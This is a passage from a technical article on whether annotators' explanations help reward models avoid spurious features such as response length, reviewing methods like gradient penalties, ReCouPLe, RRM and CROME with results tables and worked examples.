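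Such an edit can also remove something useful. Suppose h contains only quality and length, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the score gives both a weight of 0.5. The direction that varies with length is C = (0.5, 1), because quality varies with length too. With λ = 1, the edit reduces the weight on quality from 0.5 to 0.2 and the weight on length from 0.5 to −0.1. The score no longer correlates with length, but longer responses now score lower than shorter ones of the same quality. BiasReducer limits this risk by choosing λ so that accuracy on held-out preferences doesn't fall too far.

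Some features are harder to separate. *One Bias After Another* reports that removing directions from the final representation of five reward models reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer, with little loss of accuracy. But the method did not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

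None of these edits used explanations, but they suggest a comparison. A developer could train one reward model with explanations and one without, then retrain the last layer of each on the same small set of balanced pairs. If the model trained without explanations then performs as well as the other, the explanations had mainly changed how the model used features it already represented. If it still performs worse, the explanations probably changed the representation as well.

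### What each view predicts

Existing benchmarks cover only two of the four tests. RM-Bench and Arena-StyleConflict reverse a correlation, while JudgeBiasBench and the pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues use edits. The other two tests, varying the number of labels and replacing the explanations, require training new models, so a benchmark of already trained models cannot include them.

The table gives invented results for a reward model trained with explanations. Gains are in percentage points over a plain model trained on the same labels. For the third view, the first figure is for explanations that constrain the score, and the second is for explanations the model only has to predict.

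| Invented result | Explanations change features | Explanations speed up learning | It depends on the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on ordinary data, 5,000 labels | +3 | +3 | +3 / +1 |
| Gain on ordinary data, 100,000 labels | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Gain on a correlation-reversed test, 5,000 labels | +20 | +12 | +20 / +2 |
| Gain on a correlation-reversed test, 100,000 labels | +18 | +1 | +18 / 0 |
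| Score added by 100 words of filler, 100,000 labels (plain model: 0.30) | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.05 / 0.30 |
| Gain on a correlation-reversed test with shuffled explanations, 5,000 labels | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 |

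## Must the training loss tie the score to the stated reason?

If an explanation's effect depends on how it is used in training, a loss that restricts what the score can depend on should change reliance more than a loss that only adds something to learn. In the two-feature model, a penalty of μ · w_l² moved all the weight from length to quality. A neural network has no single weight for length, so researchers have looked for substitutes, but models can satisfy some of these without changing what they rely on.

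### Gradient penalties

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise gradients, or slopes. (This is a different Ross from the one who studied classifiers that write rationales.) A slope measures how fast the model's output changes when one input changes slightly. An annotator marks the inputs that should not matter for each example, and training minimises

loss = (loss on the labels) + λ₁ · Σ (A · slope)² + λ₂ · Σ θ²

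A is 1 for a marked input and 0 for any other, and the first sum covers every input of every example. The last term keeps the weights θ small, which makes the model's output vary more smoothly. In the two-feature model, the slope of the score with respect to length is w_l everywhere, so marking length gives the same penalty as before.

The researchers penalise slopes on irrelevant inputs instead of requiring large slopes on relevant ones, because a model that assigns high probability to its answer should have small slopes even on the relevant inputs.

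They tested the method on tiny images that a network could classify by either of two rules. In one class, the four corner pixels matched and three pixels at the top all differed. In the other class, neither was true. Networks trained on labels alone always learned the corner rule, but marking the corners as irrelevant made them learn the top-pixel rule instead. This took about 1,000 annotated images, or 50 if every training batch included some of them.

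A second test used handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. During training, the square's shade revealed the digit. When the shades were random at test time, accuracy was 55%. When the squares were marked as irrelevant during training, accuracy was about 96%, the same as for a network trained without squares.

The penalty could also reduce the number of labels needed. When every pixel except the corners was marked, the network reached 95% accuracy on the tiny images with fewer than 100 examples instead of almost 10,000. But marking the corners lowered accuracy until the dataset was large enough, probably because the other rule is harder to learn. So an explanation can change which feature a model uses and increase the number of labels it needs.

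λ₁ is hard to choose because ordinary validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data. Ross and colleagues suggest raising it until the label and explanation terms are about equally large.

### How a model can satisfy the penalty and still use the feature

A small slope at the training examples does not rule out a large difference between them. Suppose the rejected responses all have about 100 words and the preferred ones about 200, and a reward model includes this term in its score:

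σ((words − 150) / 5)

The slope is about 0.00001 points per word at both 100 and 200 words, so the penalty is practically zero, yet the longer response scores a full point higher.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) proved a more general version of this in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* for a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical method of fitting curves. Even if the slope is zero at every training example, the output still changes with the irrelevant feature unless the whole function is very smooth. Forcing it to be smooth can reduce accuracy.

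They instead make larger changes to the marked inputs and train the model to give the right answer anyway. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing group for three image tasks. Each task had a shortcut: a patch that revealed the digit, a laboratory background behind the leaves, or a coloured patch beside harmless skin lesions.

| Training | Digits | Plant disease | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
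| Labels only | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Larger changes | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Both | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

Larger changes work less well when the shortcut is spread over many inputs. Heo and colleagues analyse a linear model with one noisy relevant input and D irrelevant inputs that match the label exactly. When training adds random changes to the irrelevant inputs, the relevant input ends up with a share K / (K + D) of the weight, where the noise has variance 1/K. For K = 10, the share is 91% with one irrelevant input but 9% with 100. Style affects a text in many places, so the same problem could arise in a reward model.

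A similar idea has worked for a robot that learns a reward function from demonstrations. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to mark which of 19 numbers describing the scene were relevant to an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". Training then penalised any change in the reward when one of the other numbers was changed by a random amount. The method did up to 15% better than earlier language-based methods, with up to 4.7 times less data. But the robot's inputs list each object's position separately, so one can be changed without the others, whereas a text's length can't be changed without changing its words.

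For text, developers have often used attention, the weights by which a language model combines information from different words. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained classifiers to judge whether reviews were positive, with a penalty if attention in the top layer did not match the words people had highlighted. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement between attention and the highlighted words rose from 35.6 to 78.6. On two other measures of which words affected the classifiers' judgments, agreement rose only from 59.0 to 64.5 on one and barely changed on the other, from 58.5 to 58.4. The classifiers had learned to satisfy the penalty in the top layer while using other words in the layers below.

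The researchers then forced the explanation term close to its minimum, using a measure of attention that covers all the layers. This did change what the classifiers relied on, as agreement on the two other measures rose to 87.9 and 76.9, but the classifiers' score on ordinary test reviews fell from 94.4 to 91.1. The top-layer penalty had raised the average score on unfamiliar film reviews from 91.0 to 93.1 with hardly any change in reliance, though the scores varied by several points between runs. A gain on unfamiliar data therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has switched features.

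Other results with such penalties are also mixed. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) tested four language models on 14 tasks and found an average improvement from attention penalties on only six to eight tasks, depending on the model. In *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023), a network trained with a penalty did not satisfy the constraint as well on new examples.

### Matching the features of the marked region

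Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, see another problem with adding an explanation term to the loss. The label term and the explanation term can pull the weights in opposite directions, so they alternate between the two. Their image classifier consists of a feature extractor, a new mapping layer and a final part that gives the verdict. Training repeats two stages:

1. The whole network learns from the labels.
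2. The feature extractor processes a copy of the image with everything outside the marked region blanked out. The mapping layer learns to turn the features of the full image into the features of this copy.

The explanation is privileged information, because the trained network receives only the full image. It also affects the verdict directly, since all features must pass through the mapping layer.

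One task was to tell simple drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which had round heads. In some experiments, the training images also had a square in the top left corner for foxes and the top right for cats. The test images had no squares. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Training images | No squares: labels only | No squares: explanations | Squares: labels only | Squares: explanations |
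|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59.4 | 75.0 | 62.0 | 72.9 |
| 100 | 62.1 | 79.9 | 57.0 | 72.7 |
| 500 | 75.4 | 87.4 | 61.1 | 69.8 |
| 1,000 | 83.7 | 90.3 | 60.1 | 72.8 |

Without squares, the benefit of explanations shrank from 15.6 to 6.6 points with more data, which we would expect if explanations mainly sped up learning. With squares, more labels alone did not help, and explanations still added 12.7 points at 1,000 images, which looks more like a change in the features the model relies on. But at that size, the model trained with explanations still did 17.5 points worse with squares than without, so it still relied on the squares. A gradient penalty scored between 56.1% and 60.5%, no better than labels alone.

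The researchers also used 60 photographs of two bird species that differ mainly in beak size, and added a red square for one species and a green square for the other. Accuracy on clean photographs was 69.8% with labels, 73.3% with a gradient penalty and 87.8% with their method. When the squares were left out of training, models trained on labels still reached only 68.4%, so the result is weaker evidence of resistance to a shortcut than it seems. The explanations probably helped mostly by drawing attention to the beaks.

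Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their method cannot make a model use only the right reasons.

### Adding a loss for the reason

A reward model can also learn from people's preferences about individual features. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked which of two mushrooms people preferred and also which colour, shape or smell they preferred. Their loss combines the two kinds of answer:

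loss = (1 − β) · (loss on whole mushrooms) + β · (loss on individual features)

They also asked people to describe which features mattered, and assumed that any feature people left out didn't matter. They could then create new comparisons by swapping those features between the two mushrooms and keeping the label.

In the two-feature model, swapping makes the loss depend on how weight is split between quality and length. Suppose the preferred response is better by d and longer by d, and the annotator mentions only quality. The swap creates a pair in which the preferred response is still better by d but is now shorter by d. The score gaps are (w_q + w_l) · d for the original pair and (w_q − w_l) · d for the new one. For any given w_q, the total loss is lowest when w_l is zero.

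The experiments, however, measured how quickly the models learned. Peng and colleagues found that reward models needed fewer comparisons with the extra information, especially when only one of six mushroom features mattered. The advantage held for flight bookings, where GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from people's descriptions, and in a study with 36 participants. The comparisons were random, and the researchers did not test the models with a correlation reversed. The results therefore support faster learning but don't show whether the models would have resisted a shortcut.

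Participants did not take significantly longer with the full method than with plain comparisons, but each group had only 12 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers note that swapping features is much harder in text.

### How ReCouPLe splits the score

Hwang and colleagues, who described the robot choosing between red and blue boxes, developed a method called ReCouPLe to tie the score to the rationale. Their reward model turns a trajectory τ (a recording of the robot's movements and surroundings) into a list of numbers φ. A language model that stays fixed during training turns the task description into a list θ of the same length, and the rationale into another, ψ. The score is

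r = φ · θ

ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the rationale and a remainder at right angles to it:

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ψ · ψ) · ψ

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

This splits the score into r∥ = φ∥ · θ and r⊥ = φ⊥ · θ, which add up to r.

For example, take a rationale ψ = (2, 1) and a task description θ = (1, 1). Suppose a half-trained model represents lifting a large red box as (1, 3) and lifting a small blue box as (2, 0). For the red box, φ · ψ and ψ · ψ are both 5, so φ∥ is (2, 1). For the blue box, φ · ψ is 4, so φ∥ is 0.8 times ψ.

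| | Large red box | Small blue box | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation φ | (1, 3) | (2, 0) | |
| Part along the rationale, φ∥ | (2, 1) | (1.6, 0.8) | |
| Remainder, φ⊥ | (−1, 2) | (0.4, −0.8) | |
| Score from the rationale, r∥ | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Score from the remainder, r⊥ | 1 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| Total score r | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The annotator prefers the red box, and the model ranks the pair correctly, with a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.13. But most of the gap between the two scores comes from the part of the score not tied to the stated reason. ReCouPLe corrects this with three loss terms.

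The first is the reason loss, which is the Bradley–Terry loss computed from r∥ alone:

−log σ(r∥(preferred) − r∥(rejected))

In the example it is −log σ(0.6), or 0.44, so training pushes the model to explain more of the preference through the rationale.

The second term limits the influence of the remainder, and it has two variants. The equality variant penalises any difference between the two remainders:

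(r⊥(preferred) − r⊥(rejected))²

This is 1.4², or 1.96, in the example. The inequality variant only encourages the gap from the rationale to be larger than the gap from the remainder:

−log σ(gap in r∥ − gap in r⊥) + (Bradley–Terry loss on r)

Here it is 1.17 + 0.13 = 1.30.

The third term is a ratio penalty, which applies when r∥ makes up more than a share α of the total size of the two parts:

max(0, |r∥| / (|r∥| + |r⊥|) − α)

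It keeps the model from moving the whole score into the direction of the rationale, since other information may be useful for the task.

If training changed the representation so that the whole gap of 2 came from the rationale, the ordinary loss would still be 0.13, but the reason loss would fall to 0.13 and the equality term to zero. These two terms therefore distinguish between models that fit the preference labels equally well. When the trained reward model scores a response, it computes φ · θ and needs no rationale.

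### The colour-swapped tests

Hwang and colleagues tested ReCouPLe on simulated robot arms that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling, and always blue for placing and pushing. The rationale was always that the cube was larger. At test time they swapped the colours, so a reward model that used only colour would get every comparison wrong.

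They compared ReCouPLe with plain training and with a version of Peng and colleagues' method. That version adds a Bradley–Terry loss on φ · ψ, so the model has to learn something about the reason, but the rest of the score can still depend on colour. The table shows accuracy in percent after the colour swap, averaged over three training runs. Some models received a list of each cube's colour, size and position, and others received camera images.

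| Training | Picking: lists, two tasks | Picking: images, two tasks | Average of four tasks: images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, one task at a time | 54.0 | 16.7 | 32.3 |
| Plain, all tasks together | 60.0 | 16.7 | 70.5 |
| Rationale loss added | 62.0 | 29.0 | 88.9 |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 63.3 | 43.3 | 98.5 |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 82.0 | 70.7 | 98.5 |

With lists and two tasks, adding only a rationale loss gained 2 points over plain training on the same comparisons, while the equality variant gained 22. All the models picked correctly at least 94% of the time before the colours were swapped. With images, the plain models were right only a sixth of the time after the swap, so they were clearly relying on colour.

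Yet a large gain did not always require tying the score to the reason. With four tasks and images, the added loss raised average accuracy from 70.5% to 88.9%, about two thirds of ReCouPLe's improvement. With four tasks and lists, the equality variant reached 77.3% accuracy on picking, compared with 70.7% for plain training, but it did worse than either baseline on pulling.

The second term, which limits the remainder, seems essential. Across picking and placing, ReCouPLe averaged 87.2% after the colour swap, but only 72.6% without this term. Removing the ratio penalty as well left the average at 72.7%. Plain training on both tasks averaged 71.0%, so requiring the rationale to account for the preference helped very little when other features could still account for it too.

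Developers may not need a rationale for every comparison. The equality variant still reached 78.3% on picking when only 25% of comparisons had rationales. Using 16 paraphrases of the rationale raised accuracy from 82.0% to 86.7%.

The researchers also varied the number of comparisons. These are the results for picking:

| Comparisons per task | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, both tasks | 57.3 | 62.7 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
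| Rationale loss added | 54.0 | 61.3 | 62.0 | 76.0 |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 54.7 | 58.0 | 63.3 | 79.3 |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 73.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 91.3 |

Both baselines leveled off between 500 and 1,000 comparisons but then improved again, which doesn't fit Hwang and colleagues' conclusion that they quickly hit a ceiling. The equality variant's lead over plain training grew from 16 to 22 points, which is hard to explain by faster learning alone. Its lead over the added loss shrank from 20 to 15 points between 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons. On placing, neither the baselines nor the equality variant improved after 1,000 comparisons. Testing whether the gap lasts would require training on well over 2,000 comparisons.

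### Tasks with several reasons

The inequality variant gained little in the main test, but it did better where preferences had many different reasons. In one experiment, a robot pushed a puck, sometimes past a wall, and the background colour always matched the preference in training. The rationales varied, from making contact sooner to guiding the puck past the wall. When the background colours were swapped, the inequality variant was right 79.3% of the time on one task and 90.0% on the other. The equality variant was right 71.3% and 76.0% of the time, and plain training 36.7% and 22.7%.

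The equality variant assumes that nothing outside the stated reason should affect the comparison. That was true of the cubes, but one push can be better than another in several ways. A developer would have to know whether the assumption held before choosing a variant.

ReCouPLe also ranked comparisons more accurately on a task it had not trained on, picking up a puck and placing it at a goal. After training on three related tasks, its equality and inequality variants ranked 66.3% and 62.7% of comparisons correctly, compared with 54.7% for plain training and 55.3% with the added loss. Robots trained on recorded behaviour scored by ReCouPLe also succeeded more often than those trained with either baseline.

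### What the rationale contributed

ReCouPLe's projection does not guarantee that the model learns size. The language model supplies the direction ψ, but the reward model learns from the comparisons which trajectory properties to place along it. If all the comparisons came from picking, a model that placed redness along ψ could satisfy every term in the loss.

The other tasks made this harder, because the larger cube was blue in some of them while the rationale stayed the same. So the comparisons themselves contained evidence against colour. A plain model could have learned that size explained both tasks, although it could also have fit them by preferring red when picking and blue when placing. The rationale may therefore have helped the model use evidence that was already in the labels. That is a real change in reliance, but an explanation would have had the most to add if the labels had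 favoured neither size nor colour.

The task descriptions given to every model also named the right feature, as in "pick up larger cube", but the plain models still relied on colour. As in the counting task, naming a feature in the input was not enough to make the models rely on it.

The rationales were also never mistaken or dishonest, because a program generated them from the true reward. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real rationales may be noisy or costly.

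They also did not test reward models that score text. A chatbot's answer can be more accurate, clearer and more polite than the alternative, while the annotator mentions only accuracy. The equality variant would then train the model to ignore the real improvements in clarity and politeness. The projection would also preserve any bias towards length that comes with a rationale such as "more thorough".

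Two further experiments with the cubes would show how much the rationale contributes. One would train ReCouPLe on picking alone, where colour and size always agree. The other would replace "the cube is larger" with an unrelated sentence. If the unrelated sentence worked equally well, the benefit would come from sharing one direction across tasks, regardless of the rationale's meaning.

Answering this question for chatbots requires a language-model reward model and human rationales. A developer could train four versions on the same comparisons: one with labels only, one that also predicts the rationales, one with an added rationale loss, and one whose score is tied to the rationale. The developer would use enough labels that the labels-only version stopped improving, then run the editing test on length. If only the tied version still gave less credit for length, the loss would have to tie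 the score to the reason. If the version that predicts rationales did equally well, the tie would be unnecessary.

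## Can edited response pairs do the work of explanations?

ReCouPLe builds the reason into the training loss, but a developer can build it into the data instead. If an annotator rejects answer B because "B names three animals and the user asked for two", an editor can write a version of B that names two animals. The developer then adds a pair in which the new version beats B, and trains an ordinary reward model on the original and edited pairs, without the reason. Researchers call this counterfactual data augmentation. Peng and colleagues did something similar by swapping features between mushrooms, and language models now make the method practical for text.

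### Edited reviews and marked passages

The idea comes from work on text classifiers. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier project in which people edited film reviews just enough to reverse the verdict. Classifiers trained on the original reviews treated "horror" as negative and "romance" as positive, although both words only name a genre. The editors left such words alone, so the edited version of a horror review still contained "horror" but had the opposite label. Classifiers trained on both versions gave genre words little weight and did better on tweets and product reviews.

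Their analysis also gives a reason why more labels might not have had the same effect. In the two-feature model, enough data drove the weight on length to zero, but only because the model measured quality perfectly. If the noise in that measurement is as large as the real variation in quality, and quality and length have a correlation of 0.40, a linear regression gives length about a third of the total weight, however many labels it has. This is because length provides information about quality that the noisy measurement misses. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect representation of a text acts like such noise, though they call the analysis speculative.

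Marking the passages that matter in a text takes less work than editing it. To test whether marks are enough, Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, trained classifiers on film reviews with marked passages and tested them on other kinds of text. With one language model, ELECTRA, the marks made no difference on film reviews. On Yelp reviews, accuracy rose from 79.0% without marks to 84.6% when the classifier also had to predict the marks, and to 94.7% when it received only the passages that a marking model had selected. As with ReCouPLe, the larger gain came from restricting what the model's output could depend on.

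Marks did not help with deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sometimes they made results worse. Katakkar and colleagues found that people had marked 21% of the vocabulary at least once in the film reviews but 80% in the sentence task, where the same word can support either verdict. Judging chatbot answers is probably more like the sentence task, because whether a phrase is a mistake can depend on the request. For example, "three animals" is wrong if the user asked for two.

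### What an edited pair teaches

Edits work differently on response pairs than on single reviews. An edited review keeps the word "horror" and changes the label, which directly contradicts a classifier that relies on the word. But if both responses in a pair share a feature, it cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

Suppose an editor takes some responses from the two-feature model and improves them by d without changing their length. The gap on an edited pair is w_q · d, instead of the original (w_q + w_l) · d. No pair lowers the weight on length, but the edited pairs raise the weight on quality, so length ends up with less than a third of the total weight instead of half.

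For that, the developer needs pairs that differ in length but not in quality. The developer can get these by attaching an original pair to an unrelated prompt. Both responses are useless for the new prompt, so the developer labels them a tie. Their quality is equal and their lengths still differ by d, so the gap is w_l · d. The loss on a tie is lowest when the gap is zero, which happens when w_l is zero.

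### Breaking correlations without an explanation

Such ties require no explanation, and Liu and colleagues built a method, RRM (robust reward model), on mixing responses across prompts. For each prompt, they pick two other prompts at random and take their responses. A response written for the prompt beats any response written for another one, and two responses written for other prompts tie. On the ocean question, "Dolphin and shark" would beat a long, neatly formatted bread recipe, and the recipe would tie with a short poem. Each original pair yields eight new pairs with a winner and six new ties, so length and bold type often appear in losing responses.

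The method, applied to Gemma 2 9B and 700,000 original pairs, raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2% and accuracy on its hard chat questions from 51.5% to 65.6%. When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, the average length of the chosen responses fell from 2,992 characters to 1,770, and their length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%.

Liu and colleagues also planted an artefact by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of a tenth of the preferred training responses. They then added the phrase to random candidate responses. RRM picked candidates with the phrase less often than the plain reward model did. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that RRM's pairs are effective.

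A reward model could still satisfy every new label and keep its length bias by rewarding length only in relevant responses. The shorter choices suggest that, in practice, much of the reduction in bias carries over to relevant responses, but the training doesn't guarantee this.

RRM also treats every quality that does not depend on the prompt as an artefact. It counts a clear explanation and a muddled one as tied when both answer the wrong question, even though clarity is a real merit. This may partly explain why accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artefacts matter less in maths and code, but that would better explain why accuracy did not improve than why it fell.

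### How CROME builds its pairs

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* adds named features to this approach, in a method called CROME. It has five steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a prompt with its two responses and names five features that should decide quality. For a request for a table of two causes of global warming, it named accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.
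2. Gemini rewrites the rejected response to improve one named feature, and the preferred response to worsen one, changing as little else as possible. The improved version beats its original, and the worsened version loses to its original.
3. Pairs of responses, including edited ones, move to unrelated prompts and become ties. In one example, two answers about the themes of a Renaissance comedy follow a question about computer cables.
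4. A reward model trained only on the original pairs scores the new ones. The developer keeps those where its predicted probability is wrong by more than 0.2.
5. A new reward model trains on the original pairs and the surviving new ones.

The loss adds a term for ties to the usual Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = Σ −log σ(gap) + λ · Σ −½ [log σ(gap) + log σ(−gap)]

The first sum covers the original and edited pairs, and the second covers the ties. The researchers set λ to 1. The loss on a tie is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2.

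CROME never deliberately edits length or style, so the developer doesn't need a list of spurious features. Gemini selects the features that should count separately for each prompt, so format can count when a user asks for a table. But these features are Gemini's selection, not reasons given by annotators, so CROME tests whether named features help, which is a little different from testing whether people's explanations do.

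### What CROME gained

The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 pairs. The table shows percent accuracy for reward models that read both responses together. reWordBench rewrites RewardBench questions in ways that should not affect the verdict, such as adding typos or paraphrasing.

| Test | Plain training | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |
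| RewardBench, average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| reWordBench | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |
| RewardBench, correct response shorter by 100 tokens or more | 63.5 | 67.7 | 83.2 |

CROME did no better than plain training on held-out pairs from its own training set, but it did much better elsewhere. If it had only learned the annotators' preferences sooner, its score on the held-out pairs (first row) should have improved too. The last row is a correlation-reversed test for length. Plain training scored 17.7 points lower there than on RewardBench as a whole, while CROME scored only 4.6 points lower. Some of CROME's improvement on this test may have come from safety questions, though, because a correct refusal is often shorter than a harmful answer.

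CROME's advantage was smaller for scalar reward models. It averaged 85.5% on RewardBench, compared with 83.5% for RRM and 79.1% for plain training, but it scored lower than RRM on hard chat (65.8% against 69.2%).

CROME also chose better responses. Each reward model picked the best of 4, 8, 16 or 32 responses, and GPT-4 compared the picks. Leaving out ties, CROME's pick won about two thirds of the time against either plain training or RRM, whatever the number of responses. On harmful prompts, more attacks succeeded when the reward models had more responses to choose from. With two responses, about 32% to 33% of attacks succeeded for all three models. With 32, 42.1% succeeded for plain training, 41.7% for RRM and 39.4% for CROME.

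### How much the names add

CROME combines edits to named features with tied pairs, which don't require naming a feature. The researchers tested the edits with and without the tied pairs. The table shows the difference from RRM in percentage points.

| Training pairs | RewardBench | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named edits only | +3.5 | −7.0 | +13.5 | +7.0 | +9.2 |
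| Named edits, ties on unrelated prompts (CROME) | +5.4 | +0.7 | +13.2 | +7.2 | +8.1 |
| Named edits, ties between paraphrases | +3.3 | −7.6 | +13.6 | +6.8 | +9.9 |

The named edits account for all of the lead on safety, reasoning and reworded questions. On hard chat, where the worse response is superficially appealing, the edits raised accuracy by less than two points over plain training, and the ties on unrelated prompts raised it by nearly eight more. This fits the two-feature model, in which edits strengthen the right feature but only ties weaken the wrong one.

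The gain on safety and reasoning may not come from a change in reliance on spurious features. Gemini's edits pass on some information about harmful requests and mathematics that the UltraFeedback labels may not convey. With a weaker editor, Gemma 3 27B, the RewardBench average was 85.2%, which preserves about half of CROME's lead over RRM. But the reward model did more than reproduce Gemini's judgments, since Gemini scored 85.0% when it judged the RewardBench pairs itself, about three points below the reward model trained on its edits.

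Extra data doesn't explain the lead either. RRM with 50% more training data stayed at 82.6%.

In another control, the researchers replaced Gemini's features with five that are often spurious, including emoji, length and the passive voice, and average accuracy fell by 4.6 points. This drop probably overstates the value of naming the right features, because a model trained on edits to emoji and length may learn to rely on them. Asking Gemini for a better or worse version of each response without naming any feature would be more informative.

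### Starting from the reward model's own biases

CROME's features describe what should matter, while *RewardExplainer* looks for what an existing reward model rewards. A language model, called the explainer, reads two responses and the reward model's ranking of them, then proposes features that might explain the ranking, such as "restates the original equation before solving it". An editor adds the feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. The explainer is then trained to prefer proposals that pass.

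After this training, 38% to 48% of proposals passed both checks, depending on the reward model and the explainer. GPT-4o reached 35% to 38% without special training. These figures are modest, because a change of any size in the right direction counts, and about a quarter of proposals would pass if the edits moved scores up or down at random.

To find biases, the researchers examined cases where the reward model disagreed with people and kept the proposed biases that passed testing. This produced six suspected biases for RM-Mistral-7B, including padding, polished wording and an assertive tone. GPT-4o then wrote each bias into rejected responses, for instance by changing "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You should expect around 70% accuracy". Unlike CROME's edits, these directly discourage the model from rewarding the unwanted feature, because the feature now appears in the rejected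 response.

Each reward model was trained on 528 to 811 edited pairs and an equal number of ordinary ones. A control model was trained on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary. The table gives accuracy before further training, after training on ordinary pairs only, and after training on the mix. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial features, and JudgeBench tests general accuracy.

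| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

More than half of the improvement on RewardHackBench came from the ordinary pairs. The edited pairs added 2.5 to 3.1 points for the two older models and almost nothing for Skywork, the strongest of the three. They added more on JudgeBiasBench, with gains of 4.4 and 5.3 points for the older models. The loss in general accuracy was small. RM-Mistral lost 1.3 points, but it lost more with ordinary pairs alone, and Skywork lost 0.4.

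About a fifth of the explainer's training examples came from datasets of known reward-hacking patterns, which gave it some help in finding these biases. One of the six suspected biases, adding precise ranges of uncertainty, is debatable because it can make an answer more honest. A reward model trained on pairs where such ranges appear only in the losing responses may learn to penalise them everywhere.

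### When the edits teach the wrong lesson

An edit can also strengthen the feature it should weaken. *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* (Plyler, Green and Chi, 2022) studies classifiers that rate one aspect of a beer, such as its smell, from reviews that discuss several. The paper's method automatically finds the passage about smell, rewrites it to reverse the verdict and flips the label. If it picks the passage about taste by mistake, the new example trains the classifier to rate smell by what the review says about taste.

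Plyler and colleagues calculated how many such mistakes can occur before the method stops helping. If the right and wrong features predict the label equally well, edits help only when fewer than half of them target the wrong feature. The better the wrong feature predicts the label compared with the right one, the higher this limit is, because there is more to correct.

CROME therefore depends heavily on Gemini's choice of features. On 50 prompts, 70% to 74% of the features that Gemini and Gemma identified were the same. But agreement between two language models is weak evidence that they are right, because both may have learned to favour thorough, well-organised answers. If Gemini improves "completeness" by adding marginal detail, CROME will train the reward model to score marginal detail more highly. Annotators' own reasons could partly check Gemini's choices, although people can favour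 the same kinds of answers.

Edits can also leave traces that a reward model could learn to rely on. One is Gemini's general style, but in CROME this favours neither side, because Gemini writes both the improved responses that win and the worsened ones that lose. The researchers also checked that the edited pairs differed less in length than the original ones, and that improving a response did not make it more flattering. These checks cover only features the researchers thought of. Planted mistakes may also be too easy to spot. To make the answer on global warming less accurate, Gemini wrote that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter". A reward model that learns to catch errors like this may still miss the subtler ones a policy makes.

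CROME did fail badly on one of the 23 kinds of rewording in reWordBench. When the test appended other code to programming answers, CROME scored 31 points lower than RRM.

The editor's skill matters too. In the film review experiments, Kaushik and colleagues compared human edits with those of automatic systems that reversed a review's sentiment. Classifiers trained on the human edits were 5 to 22 points more accurate on Amazon reviews than those trained on the automatic edits. Today's language models edit text far better than those systems did, so the gap has probably narrowed.

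### A fair test of edits against explanations

CROME's comparisons change several things at once. To find out what the explanation contributes, a developer could train five reward models, starting from one set of comparisons with annotators' reasons. For the first three, the same language model would make the same number of edits. It would base them on the annotators' reasons for the first model, on features it names itself for the second, and only on a request for a better or worse version for the third. All three training sets would include the same ties on unrelated prompts. The fourth model would train on the ties alone, and the fifth would use the reasons in its loss, as ReCouPLe does, without any edits.

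The developer would then rewrite test responses twice, as Reber and colleagues did, to measure how much length and several features that nobody had named affect each reward model's scores. A different language model should do this rewriting, so that no reward model benefits from recognising its editor's habits.

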